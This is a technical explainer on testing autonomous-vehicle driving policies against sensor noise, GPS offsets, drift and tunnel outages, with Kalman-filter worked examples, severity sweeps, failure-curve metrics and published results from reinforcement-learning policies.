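# Testing autonomous-vehicle policies against sensor noise and GPS degradation

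## How a driving policy uses its sensors and what a robustness test changes

An autonomous vehicle measures its surroundings and its own motion many times a second. Its driving policy is the rule or trained network that turns these measurements into steering, braking and acceleration. The policy may work on raw sensor readings or on estimates made from them, such as "the car is 20 centimetres left of the lane centre". Its builders have to assume some amount of sensor error when they tune or train it, and this assumed amount is the design noise level. They also state an operating domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which the system may drive. On real roads, sensor error can exceed the design noise level and conditions can fall outside the operating domain. For example, a satellite receiver's position readings scatter more widely among tall buildings than on an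 open test track, and in a tunnel the receiver provides no position at all. A robustness test keeps the policy unchanged, deliberately degrades its sensor input and records how the vehicle drives.

### From satellite signal to steering command

In this example, a car is travelling down a city street at 15 metres per second. Its receiver picks up signals from at least four satellites, works out its distance to each and computes the position that fits those distances. Such a system is called a GNSS (global navigation satellite system). GPS is the American one, though people often use its name for all of them. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025), a study from the Polytechnic University of Coimbra, lists the ordinary sources of error: imperfect clocks, atmospheric delays, uncertainty about the satellites' orbits, and multipath, where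 a signal bounces off a building and takes a longer route to the receiver. Here, the computed position is 1.5 metres to the left of the car.

Other sensors can correct GPS errors. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures turning with gyroscopes and acceleration with accelerometers. In dead reckoning, software estimates the car's current position by adding up its measured speed and turning since the last known position. Lidar times laser pulses as they return from walls, kerbs and poles, and software matches the resulting cloud of points to a stored three-dimensional map. Cameras detect lane markings. Localisation estimates the vehicle's position and heading by combining all of these sources, a process called sensor fusion. A standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, which weights each source according to the noise level that engineers have entered for it.

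If the filter is set for half a metre of scatter in the satellite position and the true scatter is two metres, it gives that position too much weight, and part of the 1.5-metre error reaches the estimate. Suppose this puts the estimate 40 centimetres left of the car's true position. The planning software lays a path along the lane, and the controller steers to close the gap between that path and the estimated position. It moves the car to the right until the estimate is on the lane centre, which leaves the real car 40 centimetres right of centre. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so the car has lost nearly half its margin on the right, while the software's position estimate is still in the middle of the lane.

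A position that arrives a tenth of a second late also introduces error, placing this car 1.5 metres behind where it is. Lidar matching works badly where the map has few distinctive features. The Coimbra study lists tunnels among such places, and tunnels also block the satellite signal. Most vehicles have a supervision layer that monitors sensors and software and can order a fallback stop when the system can no longer drive safely. But it may not detect a steady 40-centimetre error if the readings are plausible.

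*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms from the car-safety standard ISO 26262 to distinguish a sensor problem from its effects. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error is a gap between a measured or computed value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. For example, a bent lidar bracket is a fault, the resulting measurement that places a wall 30 centimetres too close is an error, and the car no longer keeping its lane is a failure. Fault injection, the deliberate alteration or removal of sensor data during a test, does not always produce a failure, and testers use it to find out whether it does.

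### Modular software and end-to-end networks

The chain above describes modular software, in which separate programs handle perception, localisation, planning and control. A tester can read the position estimate as it passes between modules and see where an error arose. End-to-end driving replaces the chain with a learned mapping from sensor data to a path or a steering command, and developers train its parts together for the final driving task. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this approach is appealing because of what can be lost in the handovers between modules. A perception program tuned for detection scores may discard information that the planner needs. They also note that many recent end-to-end systems keep internal maps and object lists, so the two designs differ less than their names suggest.

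An end-to-end network with cameras may also use other inputs to drive. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes tests on UniAD, a prominent network of this type, that introduce position and heading errors through the data on the vehicle's own motion. A GPS problem can therefore reach such a policy even though no separate localisation module feeds it.

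Some evidence suggests that the two designs fail differently. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) reports tests of both on a full-size car in a public street, with the live sensor data corrupted. A network that maps camera images to steering failed in many ways, including steering swings so large that the run could not begin. A modular lidar system always started properly, and most of its failures were collisions with obstacles. The paper attributes the difference to both the sensor and the software design, but because both changed at once, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

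### Five kinds of degradation

| Degradation | Example on the road | Effect of averaging many readings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger random noise | A camera produces grainy images in a dim street | The error shrinks |
| Constant offset | A knock in a car park leaves the lidar pointing half a degree to one side | The error stays |
| Slow drift | A gyroscope's zero point wanders as the car warms up | Most of the error stays, and a longer average takes in more drift |
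| Outage | A tunnel blocks the satellite signal | None, as no new readings arrive |
| False signal | A roadside transmitter imitates satellites and shifts the position by one street | The error stays, and the wrong position looks more certain |

All of these except random noise are structured degradation, meaning sensor error that is not independent from one moment to the next. Radio interference can cause two of them. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise and tends to produce an outage, while spoofing sends false signals that report a wrong position. Multipath is harder to classify because its error depends on whether the car is moving. As a car moves, the reflections keep changing and the error scatters, rather like noise. When a car waits at traffic lights beside a glass facade, much the same reflection arrives at each reading, so the error behaves like an offset.

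The last column follows from how averaging affects each kind of error. Suppose each reading is the true value plus an offset b and a random part with standard deviation σ. If the random parts are independent, the average of n readings has an error of b plus a random part with standard deviation σ/√n. With σ at 2 metres, averaging a hundred readings reduces that standard deviation to 20 centimetres, but a 2-metre offset stays at 2 metres however many readings are averaged. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, accordingly defines random error as the departure from the average of infinitely many repeated measurements, and systematic error as the rest of the error.

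The benefit of averaging depends on the readings being independent. If every pair of readings has a correlation ρ, the error of the average never falls below σ√ρ. With the 2-metre scatter and a correlation of 0.25, the error stays at or above 1 metre however many readings are averaged. Software that assumes independence will still compute an ever smaller uncertainty as readings are added, which is also why spoofed readings that agree with one another are so troublesome.

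Dead reckoning sums sensor readings rather than averaging them. Woodman (2007) shows in *An introduction to inertial navigation* that a constant gyroscope bias ε produces a heading error of ε·t after time t, while independent noise produces an error that grows only with the square root of time. For one inexpensive gyroscope of that period, Woodman quotes a noise figure of 0.2 degrees per square-root hour and a bias stability limit of 70 degrees per hour. After a minute, the noise would add about 0.03 degrees of heading error, and an uncorrected bias at the limit would add 1.2 degrees. At 20 metres per second, the growing error from that bias would shift the position estimate about 12 metres sideways over the minute.

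White noise, which is independent from sample to sample, can contribute more to drift than bias does. It contributed most in Woodman's simulations of another device, whose average position error passed 150 metres in 60 seconds. That device had no wheel-speed sensor, as a car does. A tester can identify a given IMU's errors by leaving it still, so that any reading of rotation or horizontal acceleration must be an error. USAFA ECE's *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a set of course notes, explains how the variance of such readings changes when they are averaged over longer periods, and how white noise and slow wandering produce different slopes on a plot of variance against averaging time.

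### The test, step by step

1. Fix the policy. Nobody retrains the network or retunes the filter between one level of error and the next. The filter settings, the controller and the rules for a fallback stop all belong to the system under test.

2. State the design noise level. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) does this plainly: the policy trained with observation noise of 0.02, and the test levels start below that figure and go well above it. Rodić (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, gives the training noise as 0.1 in one passage and 0.2 in another, which leaves the reader unsure which of the test levels were new to the policy.

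3. Choose the degradation and its duration. A fault-injection tool for racing cars, in *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025), offers four settings for each sensor message: a delay (or a complete stop), a multiplier, a constant offset and random noise. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit for cameras, lidar and radar schedules faults in bursts and labels every affected frame, so that the tester knows afterwards what was wrong and when. Duration matters most for outages and drift, because dead-reckoning error grows with time. Five seconds without GPS and sixty seconds without it are separate tests.

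4. Raise the severity in steps, from no added error through the design level and beyond. This is the severity sweep. The steps mean more in physical units. On UniAD the GPS error had a standard deviation of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and then 4 metres. The heading error rose alongside it, from half a degree to ten degrees, so a bad result at the top level does not show which of the two did the damage. For cameras, *Lost in Fog* (2026) ties its lowest noise setting to what a typical image sensor produces and calls its highest, seven times as large, severe.

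5. Repeat each level with new random draws. If the true failure rate is 10 per cent, a hundred independent runs estimate it with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and five runs with one of 13. It also matters what the tester draws afresh. *Energy-Aware Path Following* used five new sets of noise on one trained policy, which indicates how far luck with the noise affects that policy. Rodić trained each type of policy five times and ran 100 episodes per noise level, which tests the training method as well.

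6. Record failures against the true position of the vehicle, by a definition fixed in advance. The car that sat 40 centimetres off centre would have passed any check that used its own estimate.

In tests on real roads, Lambertenghi and colleagues began each corruption at its highest severity and tried lower ones only after a failure, which avoided many risky runs. This shortcut assumes that a policy that copes with the worst level also copes with milder ones. In their own recordings, steering error rose steadily with severity for only about three quarters of the camera corruptions, so the assumption is reasonable but may not always hold.

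### The failure curve

A sweep yields a failure rate f(s) for each severity s, and plotting f(s) against s gives the failure curve. The curve's height at the design noise level is the failure rate under the conditions the builders planned for. At higher severities, it is useful to know where the curve starts to rise and how steeply it climbs. A gradual rise leaves room for a monitor to detect the problem and trigger a stop, whereas a steep one means that a slightly worse sensor can make a working system fail.

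To compare policies by a single number, one can take the area under the curve and divide it by the range of severities:

A = (1 / (s_max − s_min)) ∫ f(s) ds

This is the average failure rate if every severity in the range were equally likely, so lower is better. Rodić instead divides the area under the average reward curve by the area that would result if the reward stayed at its noise-free level, so higher is better and 1 means no loss. Because this ratio is relative to the policy's own noise-free score, a policy that drives poorly with clean sensors can appear robust because its reward has little room to fall.

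The area under a failure curve hides the curve's shape. For example, at one, two, three, four and five times the design noise, one policy might fail in 0, 0, 10, 60 and 100 per cent of runs, and another in 10, 15, 25, 40 and 60 per cent. With straight lines between the points, the areas are almost equal, at 30 and 29 per cent. Yet the second policy fails in a tenth of its runs even when its sensors work as planned, so it should not be used on a road. The curves also crossed in Rodić's highway simulation, where a policy with a memory of past readings earned less reward than the plain version at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, and more from 0.3 upwards. The area also depends on where the tester stops the sweep, so a published value needs the noise range beside it.

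### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test feeds the policy recorded data and scores its outputs. In a closed-loop test the policy's actions change what it senses next. Many closed-loop tests run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator from the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona. CARLA generates camera images, lidar scans and GPS positions for a vehicle in simulated traffic and weather. It can advance simulated time only on command, so that a slow computer does not alter the result.

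The two tests can disagree about the effect of sensor noise. Suppose one bad frame produces a steering command two degrees off. On recorded data this adds a small error, and the next frame still comes from where the human driver was. In a closed loop the car has moved off course, so the next frame may show a view the policy never trained on. Commands that jitter left and right, however, score badly on recorded data but may matter less in a closed loop, because a heavy car smooths many of them out. Guan and colleagues add that open-loop tests often penalize sensible alternatives to what the human did and usually omit other traffic's reactions, while closed-loop results depend on the controller, the simulator's physics and chance.

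Lambertenghi and colleagues used their car to measure the disagreement between steering error on recorded images and failures on the road. Simulated raindrops gave a mean squared steering error of 0.80 on recorded images, but the car still completed the route at the highest severity. A high-pass image filter gave an error of only 0.10, but one run with it ended in a collision after 96 per cent of the route. Over all the camera tests, the rank correlation between recorded-data error and failure rate on the road was 0.56, and none of the five worst corruptions on recorded data was among the five worst on the road. The tests were run on one street at 20 kilometres per hour, so the exact figures will not carry over to other settings.

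Better open-loop scores track closed-loop driving more closely. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for clean sensors. Across seven driving systems, distance from the recorded path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, too weak to distinguish from zero in so small a sample. (The seven pairs of values they list give about −0.14.) An open-loop score that checks for collisions, drivable area and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and the two scores still ranked some systems differently.

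The term "closed-loop" covers several kinds of test. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the tested car receives new simulated observations as it moves, while all other traffic replays recorded journeys and does not react to it. Such a test can show the car drifting out of its lane after a GPS error, but not whether the driver behind would have braked.

### What to count as a failure

Average reward, the score a learned policy was trained to maximise, usually combines progress, comfort and safety. It shows how much of the wanted behaviour survives the noise, but one crash among a hundred smooth runs hardly changes it. For that reason, *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) reports a separate safety cost alongside reward when it adds noise to lidar readings, with 500 traffic scenarios at each noise level. Path error measures how far the vehicle strays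 from a reference line. Lane departures also depend on the width of the lane, since a 60-centimetre error that is harmless in a wide lane puts the wheels over the line in a narrow one. Collisions are the closest measure of the harm that matters, but they depend on whether there was anything to hit, so a policy that wanders across an empty road records none.

Path error and collision rate don't always change together under the same noise, so a test that measures only path error can miss a real improvement. The UniAD tests included a correction method meant to recover performance lost to position error. At the highest severity, it recovered none of the lost path accuracy but undid about half of the increase in collisions.

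A composite score can hide the difference between a crash and a correct stop. The driving score that Wang and colleagues use multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, with a factor of 0.60 for hitting another vehicle. A car that finishes the route after one such crash scores 60, and so does a car that drives faultlessly but stops for good after 60 per cent of the route. A sensor test needs to separate these outcomes, because the second car may have made a correct fallback stop. Counting only collisions is also misleading, because a policy that halts whenever its readings turn noisy never hits anything. Its failure rate stays at zero at every noise level, even when the car has stopped in the middle lane of a tunnel.

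## A lane-keeping example: one design noise level, higher noise and a tunnel

This example uses round numbers and does not model a real vehicle. A car 1.9 metres wide drives along a straight lane 3.5 metres wide, so it has 0.8 metres to spare on each side when centred. Once a second, its GPS receiver measures the car's lateral offset, which is its distance left or right of the lane centre. A Kalman filter smooths these readings into an estimate, and the controller steers to keep the estimate at zero.

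To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the controller does this perfectly. The car's offset then equals the estimation error, and part of the car is over a line whenever that error exceeds 0.8 metres.

### The filter and its gain

The filter has two settings. The process variance Q describes sideways movement between readings that the filter cannot predict, caused, for example, by wind or a sloping road surface. It is 0.01 m², a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per update. The measurement variance R describes the GPS noise and is 0.25 m², a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, which is the design noise level. The vehicle filter in *Handling method for GPS outages based on PSO-LSTM* uses the same horizontal figure of 0.5 metres.

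Fanas Rojas, Kadav and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Resilience Assessment of GPS, IMU, and LiDAR Sensor Fusion*, give the standard equations for a filter with many quantities. With only one quantity, each update has four steps:

1. Add the unpredicted movement to the old error variance P: P⁻ = P + Q.
2. Compute the gain: K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R).
3. Move the estimate towards the reading: new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction).
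4. Reduce the error variance: P = (1 − K) P⁻.

After a few dozen updates the variances stop changing. Setting the new P equal to the old one gives

P⁻ = (Q + √(Q² + 4QR)) / 2

which is 0.0552 m² here. The gain is then 0.0552 / 0.3052, or about 0.18, so each reading moves the estimate 18 per cent of the way towards itself. The error variance after an update is 0.0452 m², a standard deviation of 0.21 metres. Smoothing has cut the half-metre GPS noise by more than half.

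### When the real noise is higher

Now let the real GPS noise have variance R′ while the filter's settings stay as they were. Call the estimation error e, the unpredicted movement w and the error in the GPS reading n. Each update changes the error as follows:

new e = (1 − K)(old e − w) + K n

The three parts are independent, so their variances add. In the steady state the true error variance V is the same before and after an update, which gives V = (1 − K)²(V + Q) + K²R′. Solving for V:

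V = ((1 − K)²Q + K²R′) / (1 − (1 − K)²)

With R′ = 0.25 m², this gives V = 0.0452 m², which matches the filter's own figure. If the noise triples to 1.5 metres, R′ becomes 2.25 m² and V becomes 0.244 m², a standard deviation of 0.49 metres. The table presents this as a small severity sweep. Its errors are standard deviations, and its chances assume normally distributed errors. A retuned filter has an R that matches the real noise.

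| Real GPS noise | Error the filter reports | True error | Chance of being over a line | True error if retuned | Chance if retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m (as designed) | 0.21 m | 0.21 m | 0.02% | 0.21 m | 0.02% |
| 1.0 m | 0.21 m | 0.35 m | 2.1% | 0.31 m | 0.9% |
| 1.5 m | 0.21 m | 0.49 m | 10.6% | 0.38 m | 3.6% |
| 2.0 m | 0.21 m | 0.65 m | 21.6% | 0.44 m | 7.0% |

Doubling the noise from its design level raises the true error by about 60 per cent, but it raises the chance of being over a line more than a hundredfold. The chance rises so much faster because the 0.8-metre error that puts the car over a line is far out in the tail of the error distribution at the design level and much nearer the middle at higher noise. At triple the design noise, the car would be over a line for about 380 seconds in an hour of driving, compared with less than one second at the design level.

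The filter's reported error stays at 0.21 metres in every row because the equations for P and K contain Q and R but none of the readings. More generally, *Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies* (2025) notes that a filter's covariance no longer represents its actual error when its model is wrong. *Performance Analysis of Distributed Filtering under Mismatched Noise Covariances* (2024) defines separate quantities for the nominal performance and the real error, and *Quantification of mismatch error in randomly switching linear state-space models* (2020) derives the true error for filters with a wrong model of motion.

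Retuning helps, but the filter tuned for 1.5 metres of noise has a gain of only 0.064, so it follows the car's real movements more slowly. If the GPS noise then returns to 0.5 metres, the formula gives this filter an error of 0.28 metres and a 0.4 per cent chance of being over a line, about 25 times the chance with the original settings. No single value of R is best for both open roads and streets between tall buildings, so an engineer who expects both would want the filter to adjust R as conditions change.

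### A constant offset in the GPS position

Suppose instead that the noise is as designed, but every GPS reading is also off by the same amount c, perhaps because a surveyor's error has shifted the map relative to the satellite coordinates. The average estimation error m then satisfies m = (1 − K)m + Kc, which gives m = c. The whole offset therefore reaches the estimate, whatever the gain K.

The gain affects only how long this takes. After N readings, the estimate has absorbed a fraction 1 − (1 − K)ᴺ of the offset. If a reflection from a building shifts the measured position for ten seconds, the original filter absorbs 86 per cent of the shift and the retuned one 49 per cent. A low gain therefore helps protect against a brief offset but not a lasting one.

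A half-metre offset with no extra noise puts the car over a line 7.9 per cent of the time, close to the result of tripling the noise. The offset may also be harder to detect. A monitor that compares each reading with the filter's prediction could detect the tripled noise, but a steady offset soon shifts the predictions as well as the readings.

### How much position error a lane allows

The 0.8-metre margin is close to a published one. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) starts from a safety target and works back to an allowable position error. The Ford researchers wanted automated driving to be about a hundred times safer than human driving in the United States, roughly the level of commercial aviation, so they set the target at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile. They assumed that one failure in a hundred leads to a fatal crash. They then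 divided the permitted failures between the parts of the vehicle and allowed localisation one failure in a hundred million hours.

They then calculated that a full-size car 1.94 metres wide in a 3.6-metre US freeway lane has a total lateral allowance of 0.80 metres, after a small deduction for bends. A car that points slightly off its direction of travel takes up more width, so they reserved part of the allowance for a heading error of up to 1.5 degrees. That left 0.66 metres for lateral position error. If errors are normally distributed, a one-in-a-hundred-million event lies 5.73 standard deviations from the mean, so the error must stay within 0.23 metres 95 per cent of the time.

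The example's filter does not meet this requirement even when its sensors perform as designed. Its error stays within 0.42 metres for 95 per cent of the time, and within 0.97 metres when the noise triples. Smoothed GPS with half a metre of noise is therefore not accurate enough on its own to keep a car in its lane at this level of safety.

The conversion to 5.73 standard deviations is rather lenient because it treats an hour of driving as a single draw from the distribution, although the error could exceed the limit at many points in that hour. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may not be normally distributed. Occasional large multipath errors would make extreme values more common than their calculation assumes. Both points suggest that the typical error would have to be smaller than 0.23 metres.

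The limit varies with the road. On local streets, with narrower lanes and sharper bends, the same full-size car has a limit of 0.38 metres, or 0.13 metres for 95 per cent of the time. Map errors also count towards the limit. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) divides the error budget equally between the map and the live position, and arrives at 0.41 metres for lane keeping on freeways. *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) objects to using one limit for every lane line. It argues that crossing the outermost line of a highway can be harmless, and that the penalty for entering a neighbouring lane should depend on the gap in the traffic there. This seems right about the danger, but a tunnel often has a wall where an open highway has a shoulder, so it may be wrong to relax the limit at the outer line there.

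### Drift in a tunnel

At the tunnel entrance the GPS readings stop, and the car continues by dead reckoning from its last estimate. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), an article on positioning in road tunnels, describes a trusted satellite position at the entrance as the anchor for everything that follows. Any position or heading error in that last estimate carries over into the estimates made inside the tunnel.

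Take the heading first. If the estimated heading is wrong by a small angle ψ (in radians), a car at speed v moves sideways relative to its estimate at v·ψ metres per second. After time t the drift is

d = v·ψ·t

At 20 metres per second, a heading error of 0.5 degrees makes the car drift 17 centimetres per second, which uses up the 0.8-metre margin in 4.6 seconds, or 92 metres of road. An error of 1.5 degrees, the most that Reid and colleagues allow on a freeway, would use it up in 1.5 seconds. Their limit accounts for the extra width of a car that points slightly the wrong way while its position remains well known, and was not meant for driving without position updates.

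A gyroscope bias starts more gently. A constant bias b makes the heading error grow as b·t, and adding up the resulting sideways speed over time gives

d = v·b·t² / 2

With a bias of 10 degrees per hour, the drift reaches 0.8 metres after about 41 seconds, when the car has travelled about 810 metres. This bias is realistic. *Odyssey* (Kurda, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of driving data for testing localisation, lists the gyroscopes in earlier collections. The secondary units in four of those collections have bias instabilities of 10 to 18 degrees per hour. The bias of a cheap sensor can be much larger before calibration.

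Speed affects only the drift caused by the bias. For a tunnel of length L, the heading formula becomes d = ψ·L, and the bias formula becomes d = b·L² / (2v). Halving the speed therefore doubles the bias drift, because the bias has longer to act. A full stop, however, gives the software a chance to measure the bias.

In practice these errors add up, so the car can leave its lane even when none of them would look alarming by itself. Suppose it enters the tunnel 0.2 metres off centre, with a heading error of 0.1 degrees and a bias of 10 degrees per hour, all towards the same side. It then crosses the line after about 14 seconds and 290 metres.

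Position error along the road matters too. If the measured wheel speed is 1 per cent too high, the estimated position is 10 metres too far ahead after a kilometre. This hardly affects lane keeping on a straight road. But if the car steers by the map and begins a 5-degree bend 10 metres too early, it comes out of the bend 0.87 metres to one side of its intended path.

### Measured drift during outages

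*Wheel-GINS* (2025) is a useful check on these formulas because it gives the sensor's grade and the length of each outage. Its street car averaged 6 metres per second and carried a low-cost IMU with a listed gyroscope bias of 200 degrees per hour. The researchers removed the GPS data for 30, 60 or 120 seconds and compared the resulting position with that of a far more accurate inertial system. With a conventional combination of IMU and wheel speed, the maximum horizontal error averaged 0.71 metres for the 30-second outages, 1.91 for the 60-second outages and 4.46 for the 120-second outages.

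The error therefore stayed just inside the 0.8-metre margin after half a minute without GPS, about 180 metres of road at that speed, but exceeded it after a full minute. These are total horizontal errors, so only part of each lies across the lane. However, 6 metres per second is slow for a road tunnel. Both formulas predict that drift over an outage of a given duration is proportional to speed, so 1.91 metres would become more than 6 metres at 20 metres per second.

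Calibration had already reduced the drift in these results. An uncorrected bias of 200 degrees per hour would produce about 10 metres of drift in 60 seconds at that speed, but the researchers had estimated the bias while the car stood still, and the filter continued to refine it while GPS was available. Each doubling of the outage multiplied the root-mean-square error by about 2.5 to 2.7. A heading error alone would give a factor of 2 and a constant bias alone a factor of 4, so the error plausibly came from a mixture of the two. While GPS was available, the same car's heading error was 0.38 degrees, close to the half degree in the example.

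Drift in a real tunnel can be much larger. In *Route-Constrained Robust Fusion Estimation for MEMS/GNSS Integrated Navigation of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drove a Xiaomi YU7 through sections of the Jinjiazhuang spiral tunnel in Hebei, China. They compared ordinary dead reckoning with a method that matches the shape of the car's recent path to the planned route and uses the match in place of a GPS reading.

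| Section | Largest deviation, dead reckoning | Largest deviation, route matching | Mean deviation, dead reckoning | Mean deviation, route matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tunnel | 386.3 m | 22.7 m | 142.9 m | 0.7 m |
| Curved tunnel | 32.6 m | 27.5 m | 7.9 m | 1.4 m |
| Several covered stretches | 23.3 m | 8.5 m | 3.6 m | 1.8 m |

Cui and colleagues do not state the length of the tunnel sections or the grade of the gyroscope, so the drift formulas cannot be tested against these figures. They had no independent record of the car's true position, so they measured deviation from the planned route. This favours route matching, which pulls the estimate towards that same route. Even so, the largest deviations with matching are many times the lane margin. The method can identify the road and keep a navigation display sensible, but it cannot locate the car within its lane, as a controller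 would need.

A better gyroscope reduces drift but costs considerably more. The reference system in *Odyssey* uses a ring laser gyroscope with a bias instability of 0.001 degrees per hour. By the bias formula, a bias that small would take more than an hour to use up the margin in a car travelling at 20 metres per second. In covered car parks, Kurda and colleagues measured a drift of about 0.3 metres over an average of 450 metres without GPS. This is an excellent result, but the gyroscope bias alone would produce far less drift, so other errors must account for most of it.

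Some studies express drift as a percentage of the distance travelled, which can make it seem harmless. *Wheel-AINS*, a test of several small IMUs mounted on a car's wheel, reports a drift rate below 0.63 per cent over 2.14 kilometres of city road, with a largest error of 13.3 metres. At a steady 0.63 per cent, a car would drift 0.8 metres in the first 130 metres.

### What lane markings and lidar would add

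In a tunnel, a camera can measure the car's offset from the lane markings directly, so each reading corrects the lateral drift that has built up. Suppose the example car also has a lane camera whose errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. During a GPS outage, the camera readings alone would keep the lateral error at about 8 centimetres, however long the tunnel.

The camera would also help outside the tunnel. The filter would weight the two sources by their assumed variances, giving 96 per cent of the weight to the camera and 4 per cent to GPS. Tripled GPS noise would then raise the true error only from 7.8 to 8.6 centimetres, and a GPS offset of 1 metre would shift the estimate by 4 centimetres instead of the full metre. But if the camera software mistook a seam in the road surface for the lane line, 96 per cent of that error would reach the estimate.

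Lane lines look much the same along their whole length, so they are little help in measuring how far the car has travelled. Where they are worn or hidden, software can still estimate the car's motion from camera images, a technique called visual odometry. *BEV-ODOM2* (2025) reports median lateral errors of 0.33 to 0.37 metres after ten seconds of this dead reckoning on recorded drives in Oxford. It compares them with a limit of 1.83 metres, half the width of a lane. But an error that large can put the middle of the car on the line. For the 1.9-metre-wide car in the same lane, the usable margin would be 0.88 metres.

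Lidar odometry measures motion by comparing each scan with earlier ones, so its errors accumulate. In *Navigation Error Characteristics of LIO-, VIO-, and RIMU-Assisted INS/GNSS Multi-Sensor Fusion Schemes* (Chiang, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a vehicle drove for seven minutes without GPS in an underground car park. With lidar odometry but no map, the root-mean-square position error was 1.22 metres. A combination of several low-cost IMUs and camera odometry had a mean error of 4.71 metres. The lidar result meets the paper's 1.5-metre requirement for identifying the correct lane, but not its 0.5-metre requirement for position within a lane.

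Many tunnels have little but smooth walls, without the pillars, corners and ramps found in car parks. A car can use the walls to measure its distance from each side, but its position along the tunnel is harder to determine because one stretch looks like the next. In one city tunnel, Kurda and colleagues found that all four lidar methods they tried failed as the car accelerated in stop-and-go traffic. The surrounding vehicles were moving together, and the software matched its scans to them instead of to the tunnel. *Thermal-LiDAR Fusion for Robust Tunnel Localization in GNSS-Denied and Low-Visibility Conditions* (2025) found in simulation that even a method designed for long corridors struggled where the walls offered almost no features.

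A successful match to a stored map removes accumulated drift, as a GPS reading would. But map matching needs a good starting guess, which gets worse the longer the car drifts. One remedy is to put something distinctive in the tunnel. Oh, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated LiDAR-Based Localization Correction Using a Dedicated Support Sign for Autonomous Vehicles*, mounted a partly reflective sign about 100 metres inside a test tunnel in South Korea and recorded its exact position in the map. Over ten runs at 30 kilometres per hour, the position error fell substantially once the car recognised the sign. The sign also gave a steadier correction than ordinary tunnel structures, although the two corrections took place in different parts of the tunnel. A car that relied on the sign alone and entered with a heading error of half a degree would use up its 0.8-metre margin after 92 metres,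 so a single sign at that distance would still come slightly too late.

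## Reinforcement-learning policies tested above their training noise

In the lane-keeping example, an engineer enters the design noise level into the filter as a number, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such setting. It learns by trial and error in a simulator, and its allowance for sensor error is spread across the weights of a neural network. Engineers can look up the training noise level in the training records, but they can only find out how the policy drives at higher levels by testing it.

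### How a policy learns from noisy readings

At each training step, the simulator knows the car's true state s, such as its distance from the path and its heading. It adds a random error n and passes the result to the network, which chooses an action a, for example how fast to turn the wheels. The simulator then moves the car and calculates a reward r from the true state. Over many thousands of steps, the training program adjusts the network's weights θ to increase the expected total reward:

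J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with aₜ drawn from π_θ( · | sₜ + nₜ)

Here π_θ is the policy, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method, limits how far a single update can change the policy's choices.

The network acts on noisy readings but is rewarded according to the car's true position, so it does better if it responds less strongly to less reliable readings. Suppose the policy makes a single correction equal to a fraction g of the car's measured offset from its path. If the true offset has variance X and the noise has variance N, the remaining error has variance (1 − g)²X + g²N, which is smallest when g = X / (X + N). For a true offset with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the best g is 0.90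 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and 0.59 when it is 0.25 metres. The table shows the error that each value of g leaves.

| Noise in training | Error with clean readings | Error with 0.1 m of noise | Error with 0.25 m of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m (g = 0.90) | 0.03 m | 0.09 m | 0.23 m |
| 0.25 m (g = 0.59) | 0.12 m | 0.14 m | 0.19 m |

A severity sweep moves along one row of this table. Moving from the upper row to the lower one shows how much performance is lost by training for more noise, the same trade-off as in retuning the filter. A real network makes many corrections and can respond differently in different situations, so it may lose less than in this example.

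### A path-following policy trained at a noise level of 0.02

Sabaa and Emam (2026) used PPO to train a policy that steers a simulated electric car along a given path at up to 8 metres per second. Their paper, *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, was cited earlier by its running title, *Energy-Aware Path Following*. Ten times a second, the policy receives 14 numbers, including the car's offset from the path, its heading error, its speed and steering angle, and the curvature and target speed 5, 15 and 30 metres ahead.

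Training ran for 450,000 steps in five phases. The schedule lists observation noise for only one, an 80,000-step phase in which the car also started up to 1.5 metres off the path. The noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.02.

That figure has no unit because the software scales the inputs before the network receives them. The software divides the offset by 5 metres and the heading error by 180 degrees, so σ = 0.02 means 10 centimetres of position noise and 3.6 degrees of heading noise. The table uses the same conversion for every noise level, on the assumption that all inputs receive noise of the same σ. The path error is the root-mean-square distance from the path, given with its standard deviation over five runs.

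| Noise σ | Position noise | Heading noise | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.314 m |
| 0.01 | 0.05 m | 1.8° | 0.308 ± 0.008 m |
| 0.02 (as in training) | 0.10 m | 3.6° | 0.369 ± 0.031 m |
| 0.05 | 0.25 m | 9° | 1.549 ± 0.546 m |
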